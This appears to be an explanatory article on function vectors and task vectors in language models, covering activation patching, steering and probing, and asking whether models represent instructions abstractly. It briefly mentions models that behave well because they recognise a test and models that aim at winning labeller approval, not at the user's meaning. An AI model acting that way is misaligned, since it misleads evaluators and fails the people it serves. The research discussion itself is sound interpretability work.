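# Internal task representations as evidence that language models understand instructions abstractly

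## What the evidence is meant to show, and the concepts needed to read it

An internal task representation is a pattern of activity inside a language model that stands for the task at hand, such as translating a word or giving its opposite. Researchers have found many such patterns, which now serve as evidence in a debate about what models learn when they are trained to follow instructions. Some hold that a model learns what the instructions mean, while others hold that it may only have picked up surface regularities that happened to earn good ratings. The difference matters because developers train a model on a limited sample of requests and then release it to people who ask for things outside that sample.

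### The InstructGPT observation

The usual early example is InstructGPT. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, made it by further training GPT-3, OpenAI's text predictor, on requests from customers and about 40 paid contractors. Over 96% of this material was in English, but the largest model could still follow some requests in other languages and answer questions about computer code. When the researchers asked in French for a short story about a frog that travels in time to ancient Greece, GPT-3 produced three more story prompts, while InstructGPT wrote the story in French. When they showed both models a short program and asked what one of its lists was for, GPT-3 returned multiple-choice options, and InstructGPT gave a prose explanation that was not quite correct.

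Ouyang and colleagues took this as a sign that their models could generalise the notion of following instructions. The evidence was slight. They did not count how often it happened, chose the prompts to illustrate the effect, and noticed that the model often answered in English when the request was in another language. GPT-3 could also do these tasks with more careful prompting, so the extra training probably taught the model little French or programming and mostly made it more likely to treat text as a request to carry out.

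Later results are mixed. *IKS-Instruct* (2026), a paper on an Indian-language dataset, reviews studies in which English instruction data transferred well to other languages, but less well to those distant from English. *Imperative Interference* (2026) compared four recent models on the same instructions in English, Mandarin, French and Spanish. Three followed instructions best in English, but Mistral did worst in English (0.726) and best in Mandarin (0.819). On one instruction about a coding workflow, Haiku scored 1.00 in English and 0.00 in Mandarin, while Gemini did the reverse. A model that responded only to meaning should not show such differences. However, translation can also change an instruction. One Mandarin version in the study had gained bold emphasis that resolved an ambiguity in the English.

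### Why behaviour alone cannot decide

Several explanations fit the frog story. The model may have an internal representation of "write a story about this" that both French and English requests activate. It may instead have learned a shallower rule, such as following a command with the kind of text it names, and that rule may happen to work in both languages. Or it may have learned to produce whatever a labeller would rate highly, which for an ordinary request is what the user wanted.

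*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of methods for studying the inner workings of models, notes that two models with identical inputs and outputs can run very different computations, one robust and the other a brittle shortcut. More varied tests can expose a shortcut, since it eventually fails. Such tests are less useful against a model that behaves well because it has recognised a test, a problem the survey also describes.

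InstructGPT is a small example of how ratings can shape a model's behaviour. When Ouyang and colleagues asked it what happens if a cannonball hits a pumpkin at high speed, its answer was that nobody could predict the result accurately. They suspect such answers arose because they had told labellers to reward humility about what one knows, which training may have turned into a tendency to hedge.

### How a transformer turns a request into an answer

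The models discussed here are transformers. A transformer receives text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a probability for every token that could come next. It builds its answer one token at a time, running again after it adds each token to the text.

Suppose that a person with a leaking roof asks a model to translate "gutter" into French. French has two common words for it, *gouttière* for the one on a roof and *caniveau* for the one in a street. The model first converts each token of the request into a vector, a long list of numbers. This vector begins the residual stream, the running vector at each token position, to which every layer of the transformer adds its output. Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, write the step for the last token as

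$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + m_\ell + \sum_j a_{\ell j}$$

Here $h_\ell$ is the residual stream after layer $\ell$, $a_{\ell j}$ is the output of attention head $j$ in that layer, and $m_\ell$ is the output of the layer's multilayer perceptron (MLP). GPT-J, one of the models they studied, has 28 layers with 16 heads in each. Because the components' outputs are added together, a researcher can isolate what a single head contributed, although a rescaling step complicates this somewhat.

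An attention head moves information from earlier token positions to the current one. It compares a "query" vector from the current position with a "key" vector from each position it can draw on, turns the matches into weights, and combines information from those positions according to the weights. In *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, Beckmann and Queloz (2025) explain that if "water", "mud" and "fish" appear near the word "bank", attention heads can bring in the information the model needs to treat it as a riverbank. An MLP works on one position at a time and transforms the information already there, often by retrieving stored facts. After the last layer, an output layer (the unembedding) converts the vector at the final position into a score for each token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities.

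The answer thus depends on the vector at the final position. The information the model extracts from "translate", "gutter" and "French" must reach that position before the model can produce the first piece of the French word. This is why many experiments examine the last token of a prompt.

A prompt can also convey a task without naming it. After "house: maison, dog: chien, gutter:" a capable model will usually continue with a French word. This is called in-context learning. The model performs a task shown by examples in the prompt, with no change to its weights (the numbers that training adjusts). Todd and colleagues extracted function vectors from such prompts. A function vector is the sum of the average outputs of a few attention heads, and it can make the model perform the same task in other contexts.

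### What each stage of training rewards

In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token across a very large body of text, which produces a base model. Developers then train the base model further to produce a post-trained model. InstructGPT's recipe illustrates the main steps.

In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate answers that people have written, with about 13,000 prompts in this case. Preference training comes next. Labellers ranked between four and nine answers to each of 33,000 prompts, and a second network, the reward model, learned to predict their rankings. For a prompt $x$ with a preferred answer $y_w$ and a rejected answer $y_l$, it minimises

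$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)$$

where $r$ is the score it gives an answer and $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The loss shrinks as the preferred answer's score pulls ahead. Reinforcement learning then adjusted the language model to obtain high scores on another 31,000 prompts, with a penalty for drifting too far from the fine-tuned version.

This process relies only on a labeller's guess about what the user intended. Ouyang and colleagues asked labellers to infer what a prompt's writer wanted, and acknowledged that the guess could differ from what the person meant. Labellers agreed with one another about 73% of the time. They were generally told to skip items they lacked the expertise to judge, although some labellers used a translation service for simple requests in languages they did not speak.

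Pretraining the largest GPT-3 took 3,640 petaflop/s-days of computation, compared with 4.9 for supervised fine-tuning and 60 for the final InstructGPT model. So much of the mechanism for recognising tasks probably existed before instruction training. *In-context Learning vs. Instruction Tuning* (2025) explores a related question, whether examples in the prompt can make a base model follow instructions without that extra training. A task representation in a base model is therefore evidence about what text prediction produces, but it cannot show what goals preference training later gave the model.

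### Four tools for looking inside

Probing means training a small classifier to predict a property, such as the target language of a translation, from a model's activations (the vectors it computes while processing text). *Probing Classifiers* (2021) notes that researchers often take good performance to show that the information is readable or extractable. But a flexible classifier can also exploit noise, so Barez and colleagues recommend comparing it with one trained on random labels.

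Activation patching measures an internal activation's causal effect on a model's output by replacing it with one saved from another run. Usually the saved activation comes from a different input (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024, *How to use and interpret activation patching*). Suppose a model is asked to answer in Spanish, and one of its activations is replaced with one from a run that asked for French. If the model then answers in French, the inserted activation carries something that affects the choice of language.

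Steering adds a vector to the residual stream to change what the model does, and a multiplier scales the vector. Beckmann and Queloz recount a well-known case in which researchers amplified a direction associated with the Golden Gate Bridge inside Claude 3 Sonnet to ten times its normal maximum. When asked about its physical form, the model then answered that it was the bridge.

The logit lens passes an intermediate activation through the model's own output layer to show which words the model would assign the highest probability if computation stopped there. Early layers may encode information in a form that the output layer cannot decode, so an uninformative result does not prove that the information is absent.

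### Information that is present and information that is used

A probe or a logit lens can show that an activation contains some information, but not that the rest of the model uses it. The model may use much less information than these methods find.

Karim, Sheaib and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Deficits in Language Models*, gave models prompts that assigned values to two names, inserted filler text, and asked for the first value. In one setting, they looked only at cases where Qwen2.5-3B had chosen the wrong value. A simple probe on the final layer still recovered the right one 74% of the time, against about 2% by chance, so the layer's vector contained information about the right answer that did not determine the output.

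Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, studied very small models that learned to close nested brackets in the right order. The nesting depth was easy to decode from the residual stream, but deleting the directions that encoded it left accuracy unchanged on the harder versions of the task. Blocking the attention link from the closing bracket to its partner reduced accuracy on widely separated pairs by about 97 percentage points, while blocking a random link reduced it by 1.4 points. Further interventions nevertheless suggested that the model uses depth when computing where to attend. Barez and colleagues add that a deletion may change nothing because the model holds a second copy of the information elsewhere.

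The same mismatch appears in a full-sized language model. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) broke a probe that separates true from false statements in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct into component features. Removing features that mattered to both the probe and the model's behaviour flipped up to 27% of the model's outputs. Removing the same number of features that mattered only to the probe flipped 6%, and removing random features flipped 1%. Conversely, *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) found activations in image models that count objects which influenced the answer even though a probe could barely read the count from them.

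Philosophers have built this distinction into the definition of a representation. *Representation in large language models* (2025) distinguishes information that a probe can decode from information that later layers can use. *Use and usability* (2026) argues that information may not count as a representation if no other part of the system receives it.

If an intervention such as adding a vector makes a model translate, the vector can cause translation, but the model may not use it when someone types an ordinary request. Barez and colleagues warn that steering a model this way can disturb several features at once, or work through pathways that have little to do with the normal mechanism.

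### Four claims of rising strength

An argument from internal representations to learned intent has to establish four claims. The request to translate "gutter" can illustrate all of them.

1. The model represents the task. Some internal state stands for translating English into French, differs from the state for giving an opposite, and affects the output.

2. The representation is the same across wording, format and language. The state recurs when the person writes "What do the French call a gutter?", when the prompt contains only pairs of English and French words, and when the request itself is in Spanish.

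3. The model uses it when it follows written instructions. If a researcher leaves the request as it is and swaps the internal state for the one that stands for opposites, the model stops translating.

4. The model aims at what the instructor means. The person with the leaking roof needs *gouttière*. A labeller who knows no French might approve *caniveau* just as readily, so a policy of winning approval would not favour the right word. A model that aimed at the person's meaning would give *gouttière*, or ask which gutter they had in mind, even if nobody could catch the mistake.

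A correct answer in the last case would still prove little, because a good text predictor will often produce *gouttière* after a mention of a roof. Evidence from training data is similarly limited. Influence functions estimate how a model's output would change if one training example had slightly more weight. They can provide evidence about whether the model generalises by meaning or by wording, which is relevant to claim 2. Claim 4 does not follow from the first three claims, because a model that sought approval would also need to work out which task the person had set, and could fully satisfy those three.

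## Vectors that carry a task learned from examples

The evidence for claim 1, that a model represents a task and that this representation affects its output, comes largely from two papers released in October 2023. Todd and colleagues built function vectors from the outputs of attention heads. Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023), in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, worked with the whole residual stream at one token. Both groups used prompts that show a task through examples without naming it.

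### Finding the heads

In a crude first test, Todd and colleagues gave GPT-J many prompts made of words and their opposites, and averaged the residual stream at the last token after layer 12. When they added this average to the residual stream while the model processed a new word with no examples, GPT-J produced the word's opposite 24.3% of the time. The average evidently contained some information about the task, along with everything else the model had computed at that position.

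To isolate the relevant part, they turned to the attention heads, which bring information from the examples to the last token.

Their method has four steps. The first is to record what each head normally does during a task. For a task $t$, they took 100 prompts, each with ten correct examples followed by a query word, and kept to prompts that the model answered correctly. They averaged each head's output at the last token:

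$$\bar a^{\,t}_{\ell j} = \frac{1}{|P_t|}\sum_{p \in P_t} a_{\ell j}(p)$$

Here $P_t$ is the set of prompts and $a_{\ell j}(p)$ is the output of head $j$ in layer $\ell$ on prompt $p$. Because the words differ from prompt to prompt, the average mostly keeps what the prompts have in common.

Next, the researchers shuffled the answers in the prompts, so that "hot" might be paired with "slow" and "tall" with "cold". A shuffled prompt has the same layout and similar vocabulary, but its examples no longer show a consistent relation, and the model is less likely to answer the query correctly.

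The third step is activation patching. While the model ran on a shuffled prompt $\tilde p$, they replaced the output of a single head with that head's average from the correct prompts. The causal indirect effect (CIE) of the head is the resulting rise in the probability of the right answer $y$:

$$\text{CIE}(a_{\ell j} \mid \tilde p) = f(\tilde p \mid a_{\ell j} := \bar a^{\,t}_{\ell j})[y] - f(\tilde p)[y]$$

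Suppose a shuffled prompt about opposites ends with "dark", and the model gives "light" a probability of 0.05. Patching in one head's average raises the probability to 0.30. The head's causal indirect effect on this prompt is 0.30 − 0.05 = 0.25. If its effects on two other prompts are 0.04 and 0.01, its average effect over the three prompts is 0.10.

Todd and colleagues averaged in this way over 25 shuffled prompts per task, and then over 18 tasks, to give each head an average indirect effect:

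$$\text{AIE}(a_{\ell j}) = \frac{1}{18 \times 25}\,\sum_{t=1}^{18}\,\sum_{i=1}^{25} \text{CIE}(a_{\ell j} \mid \tilde p_{t,i})$$

Here $\tilde p_{t,i}$ is the $i$-th shuffled prompt for task $t$, and 18 is the number of tasks for GPT-J. Averaging over tasks favours heads that matter for many tasks over those that matter for only one. The measured effects were much smaller than in the worked example. The strongest head in GPT-J had an average effect of about 0.053, and the strongest in the largest Llama 2 model about 0.037, so no single head carries the task.

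The last step is therefore to add up the strongest heads. With $\mathcal{A}$ as the set of heads that have the highest average effects, the function vector for task $t$ is

$$v_t = \sum_{a_{\ell j} \in \mathcal{A}} \bar a^{\,t}_{\ell j}$$

For GPT-J, the set contains 10 of 448 heads, since adding more helped little on most tasks. For Llama 2 70B, it contains 100 of 5,120. Within each model, the set is the same for every task, and only the averages change. Most of the GPT-J heads are in the early-middle layers. At the last token, they attend mainly to the answers in the examples, such as "maison" and "chien" in a translation prompt.

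### What the vector does in new contexts

To test a function vector, Todd and colleagues added it to the residual stream at the last token of a new prompt, about a third of the way through the layers. Some prompts contained only a query word, while others contained ten examples with shuffled answers. The main results are averages over six tasks: giving opposites, capitalising words, naming capital cities, translating from English to French, forming past tenses, and forming plurals.

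| Model | Query only | Query only, vector added | Shuffled examples | Shuffled examples, vector added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J (6 billion parameters) | 5.5% | 57.5% | 39.1% | 90.8% |
| GPT-NeoX (20 billion) | 6.7% | 57.1% | 32.5% | 90.7% |
| Llama 2 (70 billion) | 8.2% | 83.8% | 52.3% | 96.5% |

A bare query word does not indicate which task to do, so the low starting figures do not mean that the models lack these skills. The accuracies also cover only items that the model already gets right after ten examples. The 57.5% for GPT-J thus means that the vector alone produced a little over half of the correct answers that ten examples did. The results barely changed when the researchers dropped this restriction.

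Choosing the heads made a large difference. Adding the average residual stream at the same layer, as in the crude test, raised GPT-J's accuracy on bare queries to only 9.5%. On 34 further tasks, function vectors reached 46.1% accuracy in GPT-J and 74.2% in Llama 2 70B. They had little effect in GPT-J on a few tasks, including giving synonyms and judging whether a film review was positive.

The vectors came from prompts in a question-and-answer layout, so they might have worked only in that layout. Todd and colleagues tested them in 20 others, with labels such as "input" and "output" or "x" and "f(x)". On queries without examples, the vectors raised GPT-J's accuracy from 6.2% to 40.0%. The effect is clear but varied considerably, with a standard deviation of about 17 percentage points across the results. The evidence on claim 2 includes later work on how far such vectors depend on format.

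They also placed query words in ordinary sentences and counted a success if the right opposite appeared within the next five tokens. Adding the opposites vector raised GPT-J's accuracy from 0.3% to 67.7% after "When I think of the word 'x', it usually means". It even raised accuracy from 2.4% to 52.7% in a sentence that called for a synonym. In one case the vector overrode the sentence's plain meaning, and the model wrote that "erroneous" can be understood as a synonym for "correct".

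French translation was less reliable, with success rates between 19.0% and 51.2% depending on the sentence. Sometimes GPT-J translated the word and then kept writing in French, even though the vector came from single-word examples. The vector may therefore encode both the translation task and a more general tendency to write in French.

### A trigger for a procedure stored elsewhere

A simpler explanation for these results is that a vector could raise the scores of a whole class of words, such as capital cities, and the right one would sometimes score highest. The logit lens gives this some support. When Todd and colleagues passed the vectors directly through GPT-J's output layer, the capitals vector gave "Moscow", "Bangkok" and "Paris", and the past-tense vector gave words like "received" and "changed".

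The vector's effect falls sharply when it is added about two thirds of the way through the network, and is close to zero near the end. If the vector only raised scores, it should work at least as well in the last layers, because the residual stream would carry it straight to the output. So where the vector does work, later layers must be using it to produce the answer.

Opposites provide a second argument. In some models of word meaning, a relation between words corresponds to adding a fixed vector $v$, which moves a word to its partner. This cannot work for opposites, because the same $v$ would have to lead from "big" to "small" and back again:

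$$\text{big} + v = \text{small}, \qquad \text{small} + v = \text{big} \quad\Rightarrow\quad 2v = 0$$

A single function vector makes GPT-J give opposites in both directions. Adding a fixed offset to word vectors could not do this, because the offset would have to be zero, which would leave every word unchanged. A vector for "next item" turns Sunday into Monday, December into January and "z" into "a", so it also handles sequences that return to their starting point.

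The answers are also specific to the query. Adding the capitals vector to a prompt about Syria raised the log-probability of "Damascus" by 4.9 and that of "London" by 2.2. The vector came from an average over many countries, so the link between Syria and Damascus must come from the rest of the model.

In a fourth test, which gave less clear-cut results, Todd and colleagues built new vectors to match the distribution over words that the originals produced when passed through the output layer. Vectors that matched only the top 100 words mostly failed, with 4.8% accuracy on opposites against 48.2% for the original. Matching the entire vocabulary recovered most of the effect for opposites (39.6%), but much less for capitals (29.0% against 83.2%). A function vector seems to consist partly of information about likely answers, and how much depends on the task.

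Todd and colleagues compare a function vector to a reference in a computer program, which can call a procedure without containing its code. On their project page, they write that the vector triggers a procedure in the model rather than performing the task directly. The English-French vector would not give the person with the leaking roof the word *gouttière* if the model had never learned it.

The vector might not specify which of the two French words to use either. In a similar case, the query was "advertisement" and the answer in the test data was *publicité*, but the vector also raised the probability of the first pieces of *annonce*, another correct translation. It represented the task of translating, but not which of the two valid translations the user needed.

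### Combining tasks by addition

If function vectors represent parts of tasks, adding and subtracting them might produce new tasks. Todd and colleagues tested this with lists such as "Italy, Russia, China, Japan, France". They extracted one vector for copying the first item (Italy), one for copying the last (France) and one for naming the capital of the first (Rome). They then calculated a vector for naming the capital of the last (Paris):

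$$v_{\text{last capital}} = v_{\text{last copy}} + v_{\text{first capital}} - v_{\text{first copy}}$$

In GPT-J, the calculated vector gave the right answer 60% of the time, compared with 15% for a vector extracted in the usual way from examples of the combined task and 32% for ten examples in the prompt. These figures cover all items, including ones the model fails with examples, so the examples had not elicited everything the model could do.

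Other combinations worked poorly. For translating the last word of a list into French, the calculated vector scored 6% in GPT-J and 17% in Llama 2 70B, compared with 45% and 84% with ten examples. The successful cases suggest that models partly separate selecting an item from transforming it, but the failures show that this separation is not general. On the capitals task, the calculated vector reached 94% in Llama 2 70B but only 37% in the 13-billion-parameter version, though bigger models do not always do better.

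### Splitting the computation in two

Hendel and colleagues approached the same phenomenon from learning theory. A conventional learning algorithm takes a set of examples, works out the parameters of a rule, and then applies the rule to new cases without looking at the examples again. They asked whether in-context learning could be divided in the same way. In their notation, $S$ is the set of examples, $x$ is the query and $T$ is the transformer:

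$$T([S, x]) = f(x;\, \mathcal{A}(S))$$

In this equation, the learning step $\mathcal{A}$ compresses the examples into a task vector $\theta$, and the rule-application step $f$ produces an answer from the query and $\theta$ alone. A transformer does not have to work this way, because any of its layers can attend to both the examples and the query.

The correct answer to the prompt "apple → red, lime → green, corn →" is "yellow". Hendel and colleagues assumed that the first $L$ layers form the task vector at the final arrow, and that the remaining layers apply it. To extract this vector, they replaced "corn" with a dummy query, such as "plum", and saved the residual stream at the final arrow after layer $L$. Keeping "corn" would have made this a poor test, because the early layers might already have begun to compute its colour.

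They then gave the model a second prompt that contained only "corn →", and replaced the residual stream at its arrow after layer $L$ with the saved vector. The second prompt has no examples from which to infer a rule, and the saved vector comes from a prompt that didn't include the word "corn". If the model answers "yellow", it must have combined "corn" with a rule carried by the vector.

They ran this experiment on seven models with 2.8 to 30 billion parameters, including GPT-J, and chose the best $L$ for each model on separate data. The 18 tasks covered simple operations on letters, translation, grammar and factual knowledge. Averaged over the tasks, the procedure kept about 80 to 90% of the accuracy each model achieved with examples in the prompt. Without the inserted vector, accuracy was 10 to 20%.

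The averages hide large differences between tasks. LLaMA 13B named capital cities correctly 84% of the time with the vector and 86% with examples. Pythia 2.8B translated English into Spanish correctly only 26% of the time with the vector, compared with 76% with examples. GPT-J did better with the vector than with examples at giving the next letter of the alphabet (100% against 86%).

To test whether the vector reflected the task or the examples, Hendel and colleagues extracted 50 vectors per task from LLaMA 7B, each from different examples and a different dummy query. Vectors for the same task lay closer together than vectors for different tasks. Applying the logit lens to the vectors sometimes produced words that described the task but had not appeared in the prompt. For translation from French in LLaMA 13B, the top 20 words included "English" and "translate". In GPT-J, the same task produced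 an uninformative list that began with "other", "name" and "the".

The first experiment shows that a model can use the vector to perform a task when it has no examples, but not that it normally relies on the vector when examples are available. To test this, Hendel and colleagues gave a model examples of one task and inserted the vector for another, while the later layers could still attend to the examples.

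The model usually followed the inserted vector rather than the examples. When the examples showed verbs changed to the past tense and the vector was for the "-ing" form, the model gave the "-ing" form 95% of the time. When the examples showed the next letter and the vector was for a capital letter, it gave the capital 77% of the time. In the third pair, the examples showed the last item of a list and the vector was for the first, and the model gave the first item 78% of the time.

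This third result is weaker evidence than it seems. The LLaMA models picked the first item in 77 to 96% of cases with no examples or vector. Replacing the residual stream also removes any information about the original task stored there, which might make the model default to picking the first item. The verb-form results do not have this problem, because the models almost never produced those forms without examples or a vector.

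### What the two experiments establish

Together, the two papers make a strong case for claim 1 within a narrow range. The vectors are causal, since inserting one changes what the model does. A vector from one set of examples also works on new words and often in prompts that look very different. The two groups found this independently, with different methods and mostly different models.

The range is narrow because nearly all the tasks map a short input to a single word or label. Hendel and colleagues used only one-token answers, and Todd and colleagues generally checked only the first token of longer ones. Neither group tested a task like writing a story about a frog, where the model must follow a request over hundreds of words. Hendel and colleagues expected that more complex tasks might need more than one vector. In *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, Dong, Jiang and colleagues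 (2025) suggest that this may be because an inserted vector does no more than a single example would.

The experiments used only base models and presented tasks through examples, so they do not show what happens when a person types "translate this into French". Separate research has had to examine written instructions. Still, the results confirm that training a model to predict text is enough to give it internal states that select a task.

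### Competition from a simpler mechanism

Before work on function vectors, researchers explained in-context learning largely as a kind of copying by induction heads, which are attention heads that continue repeated patterns. If a text contains "A B" and "A" appears again, the head attends to the "B" that followed the first "A" and makes another "B" more likely. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) proposed that these heads play a major part in in-context learning generally, including in large models. If they accounted for most of it, a model's success with examples would be much weaker evidence that it represents tasks.

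The two mechanisms are hard to separate because some heads take part in both. In GPT-J, three of the ten heads behind the function vectors also behave like induction heads on repeated random tokens. Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared the two mechanisms in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. They scored every head for induction and for its causal indirect effect, and took the top 2% on each measure. The two groups did not overlap in seven models, and overlapped by 5 to 15% in the other five. But heads that scored highly on one measure also tended to score well above average on the other.

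They then disabled heads by replacing their outputs with an average across tasks, and measured accuracy on prompts with ten examples. Disabling either group reduced accuracy at first. But when they spared heads that also belonged to the other group, disabling induction heads in models with more than 1 billion parameters did about as little harm as disabling random heads, while disabling function-vector heads still reduced accuracy substantially. They tested the heads on different tasks from the ones used to find them, so the heads' importance carried over to new tasks.

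Yin and Steinhardt attribute much of the disagreement with earlier work to what researchers measured. Earlier studies measured how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. In models with over 345 million parameters, this measure depends more on induction heads than on function-vector heads, while accuracy on a task shown by examples depends more on function-vector heads. Model size also matters, since both kinds of head had similar effects on accuracy in the smallest model. In larger models, at least, copying does not explain the function-vector results.

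### How the vectors arise in training

The Pythia models are useful for studying how abilities develop because their creators released copies saved at different points in training. Yin and Steinhardt examined eight of these points in seven models. Induction heads appeared at around step 1,000 of 143,000. Function-vector heads appeared at around step 16,000 and kept strengthening until training ended. Accuracy on prompts with examples began to improve at about the same time as the induction heads appeared, so function vectors probably contributed little to the earliest gains.

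Many of the heads that carry function vectors began as induction heads, and their induction scores fell as their function-vector scores rose. Yin and Steinhardt never saw a head change in the other direction. They offer two explanations. The first is that induction may help the model develop the more effective function-vector mechanism, after which the model largely abandons induction. However, some function-vector heads never showed induction. The second is that these heads may combine induction with something else, and their induction scores fall only because they perform several functions. This second explanation is hard to reconcile with the damage caused by disabling function-vector heads that show no sign of induction. Removing induction heads during training would test the first explanation more directly.

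Models can learn a task from examples without forming a compact task vector. Yang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, trained small transformers from scratch on artificial problems. In one problem, the model had to infer from examples the hidden weights that turned six input numbers into an output. Inserting a vector saved from a run with examples into a run without them gave a three-layer model a mean squared error of about 0.25, compared with 1.2 for guessing. This was still worse than giving the model the examples. Deeper models tended to spread the information over several layers, and in eight-layer models a single vector was almost useless, even though the models performed well with examples. The input format also affected whether a vector formed.

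Yang and colleagues produced strong vectors by changing the training objective. They kept the usual penalty for wrong predictions and added one for wrong answers when the model had only the query and a vector from a chosen layer. When that layer was in the middle of the network or later, the model did nearly as well with the vector as with the examples. In some tests, these models also performed better under unfamiliar conditions, such as a task that changed partway through the prompt. A compact representation can therefore help a model, but ordinary training may not produce one.

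In *Emergence and Effectiveness of Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, Han, Song and colleagues (2024) studied why a model would separate tasks internally. They trained a small transformer on four families of problems, each depending on a different four of 16 input numbers. Early in training, the internal states for all four families overlapped, and the model behaved as if any of the 16 numbers might matter. When the states for one family separated from the rest, the model began to use that family's structure. The same happened later for the other three. The researchers confirmed the link with activation patching. Inserting the average state of another family greatly increased the error if the model had already separated the two families, but had little effect if it had not.

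The representation of a task and the procedure that uses it thus developed together, which fits the idea of a function vector as a trigger. In another experiment, Han and colleagues mixed several kinds of regression that a model could solve with a single method, and the model did not form clearly separate states. It seemed to distinguish tasks when it had to do something different for each. Han and colleagues also report related patterns in Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 models, and during pretraining in OLMo-7B. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) reports that tasks with similar function vectors improve along similar paths during pretraining, in models with 410 million to 13 billion parameters.

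What happens when a model meets a task it did not see in training? Yan, Yang and Zhong (2026), in *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers*, studied this with small transformers that predicted, among other things, the rolls of loaded dice. Each die was a separate task, and the model had to infer from the rolls which one it was dealing with. They found that the residual stream at position $t$ was approximately

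$$h_t \approx \mu_t + \sum_k \beta_{t,k}\,\theta_k + \nu_{s_t}$$

where $\mu_t$ is the average state at that position, $\nu_{s_t}$ depends on the current token, and $\theta_k$ is the vector for task $k$. The weights $\beta_{t,k}$ add up to 1 and closely followed the probability of each task given the rolls so far. After a few rolls, the model might hold a blend of 70% of one die's vector and 30% of another's. When the researchers set the weights themselves, the model's predictions shifted towards the corresponding blend.

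Models trained on a wide enough variety of dice could also predict dice they had never encountered, but they used a different part of the residual stream to do so. Removing the directions that held the task vectors eliminated all of the model's gain from context on its main training tasks, but only 12% of its gain on new ones. Removing a second set of directions, almost at right angles to the first, eliminated 4% of the gain on the main tasks and 96% of the gain on new ones.

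Yan and colleagues found a similar division in 12 pretrained language models, using Todd and colleagues' word tasks and unnatural variants of them. Their evidence is weaker because they observed the models' internal states without intervening on them. If the division holds in large models, task vectors mainly show how a model recognises a task it already knows. But the dispute over instruction-following is largely about requests that differ from those in training, and a model might handle some of these by other means.

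## Where the task vectors stop being abstract

According to Claim 2, a task has the same internal representation however a person presents it. Function vectors provide encouraging but limited evidence for this. Todd and colleagues' vectors kept much of their effect in 20 new layouts, but those layouts mainly changed the labels around a word and its answer. A multiple-choice question is a bigger change, because the model must pick the answer from several options and reply with a letter. A vector that represents only "give the opposite" should be the same in both formats.

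Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2025), in *Analogical Reasoning Inside Large Language Models*, write this requirement as

$$f(t(x)) = f(x) \quad \text{for every } t \in \mathcal{T}$$

Here $x$ is a prompt that shows a relation between words, $t$ is a change that leaves the relation intact, such as a new format or language, and $f(x)$ is the representation the model forms. No one expects a language model to meet this condition exactly, so it is more useful to ask how close it comes.

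### Comparing one relation across formats

A year later, the same three researchers ran a larger test in *Causality ≠ Invariance* (Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson, 2026). They used seven relations: opposites, synonyms, categories ("apple" and "fruit"), causes and effects ("rain" and "wet"), translations, past tenses and plurals. Each relation appeared in three formats: English word pairs, French or Spanish word pairs, and English multiple-choice questions. In one multiple-choice prompt about opposites, "spherical" came with the options "unconstitutional", "flat", "demand" and "healthy", and the correct reply was "(b)". Each combination of relation and format had 50 prompts, for a total of 1,050. The models were Llama 3.1 with 8 and 70 billion parameters, and Qwen 2.5 with 7 and 72 billion.

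The researchers used representational similarity analysis, a method from neuroscience, to find attention heads that treat a relation alike in every format. For each head, they recorded the output at the last token of every prompt and calculated the cosine similarity of each pair of outputs, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. A perfectly abstract head would show a similarity of 1 for two prompts that share a relation and 0 for any other pair. The head's score is the rank correlation between its measured similarities and these ideal ones.

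An invented example with four prompts shows how the score works:

| Pair of prompts | Ideal pattern | Head A | Head B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opposites as word pairs, opposites as multiple choice | 1 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| Plurals as word pairs, plurals as multiple choice | 1 | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| Opposites and plurals, both as word pairs | 0 | 0.30 | 0.90 |
| Opposites and plurals, both as multiple choice | 0 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
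| Opposites as word pairs, plurals as multiple choice | 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Opposites as multiple choice, plurals as word pairs | 0 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

Head A responds mostly to the relation and scores 0.83, the highest score possible with these six pairs. Head B responds mostly to the format and scores 0.

A concept vector is a sum of head outputs, like a function vector, but it uses the heads that score highest on this measure, which does not take the model's answer into account.

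### Two sets of heads

The function vectors grouped by format. For the same relation, function vectors from open-ended and multiple-choice prompts were nearly orthogonal. In Llama 3.1 70B, function vectors from the same question type had an average similarity of 0.90. Concept vectors grouped mainly by relation, but format still had some influence, with an average similarity of 0.55 within a question type.

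Function vectors still grouped by format when Opiełka and colleagues used multiple-choice prompts that asked for the word itself instead of a letter, so the difference between letter and word answers doesn't seem to explain the grouping. In Llama 3.1 70B, three heads ranked among the ten most influential in every format. Their outputs distinguished the relations within multiple-choice prompts, but the outputs for the same relation were again nearly orthogonal between multiple-choice and open-ended prompts. A function vector therefore seems to represent a relation in a particular format, such as opposites in a multiple-choice question.

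The two methods also picked out mostly different heads. The top 20 heads from each method had none in common in Llama 3.1 70B, one in Llama 3.1 8B, one in Qwen 2.5 72B and four in Qwen 2.5 7B. The top 100 had between 6 and 39 in common, which is more than chance would produce. Both kinds of head are in similar layers.

Concept vectors are more consistent partly because the researchers chose the heads for consistency. Steering is a better test, because choosing heads this way doesn't guarantee that their vectors will affect what the model writes.

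### Steering with each kind of vector

For the steering test, Opiełka and colleagues wrote prompts with two conflicting tasks: three examples of one relation, then two examples of English-to-French translation, then a query word. The models tended to translate the query word. The researchers added a vector for the first relation at the last token and measured how much this raised the probability of that relation's answer.

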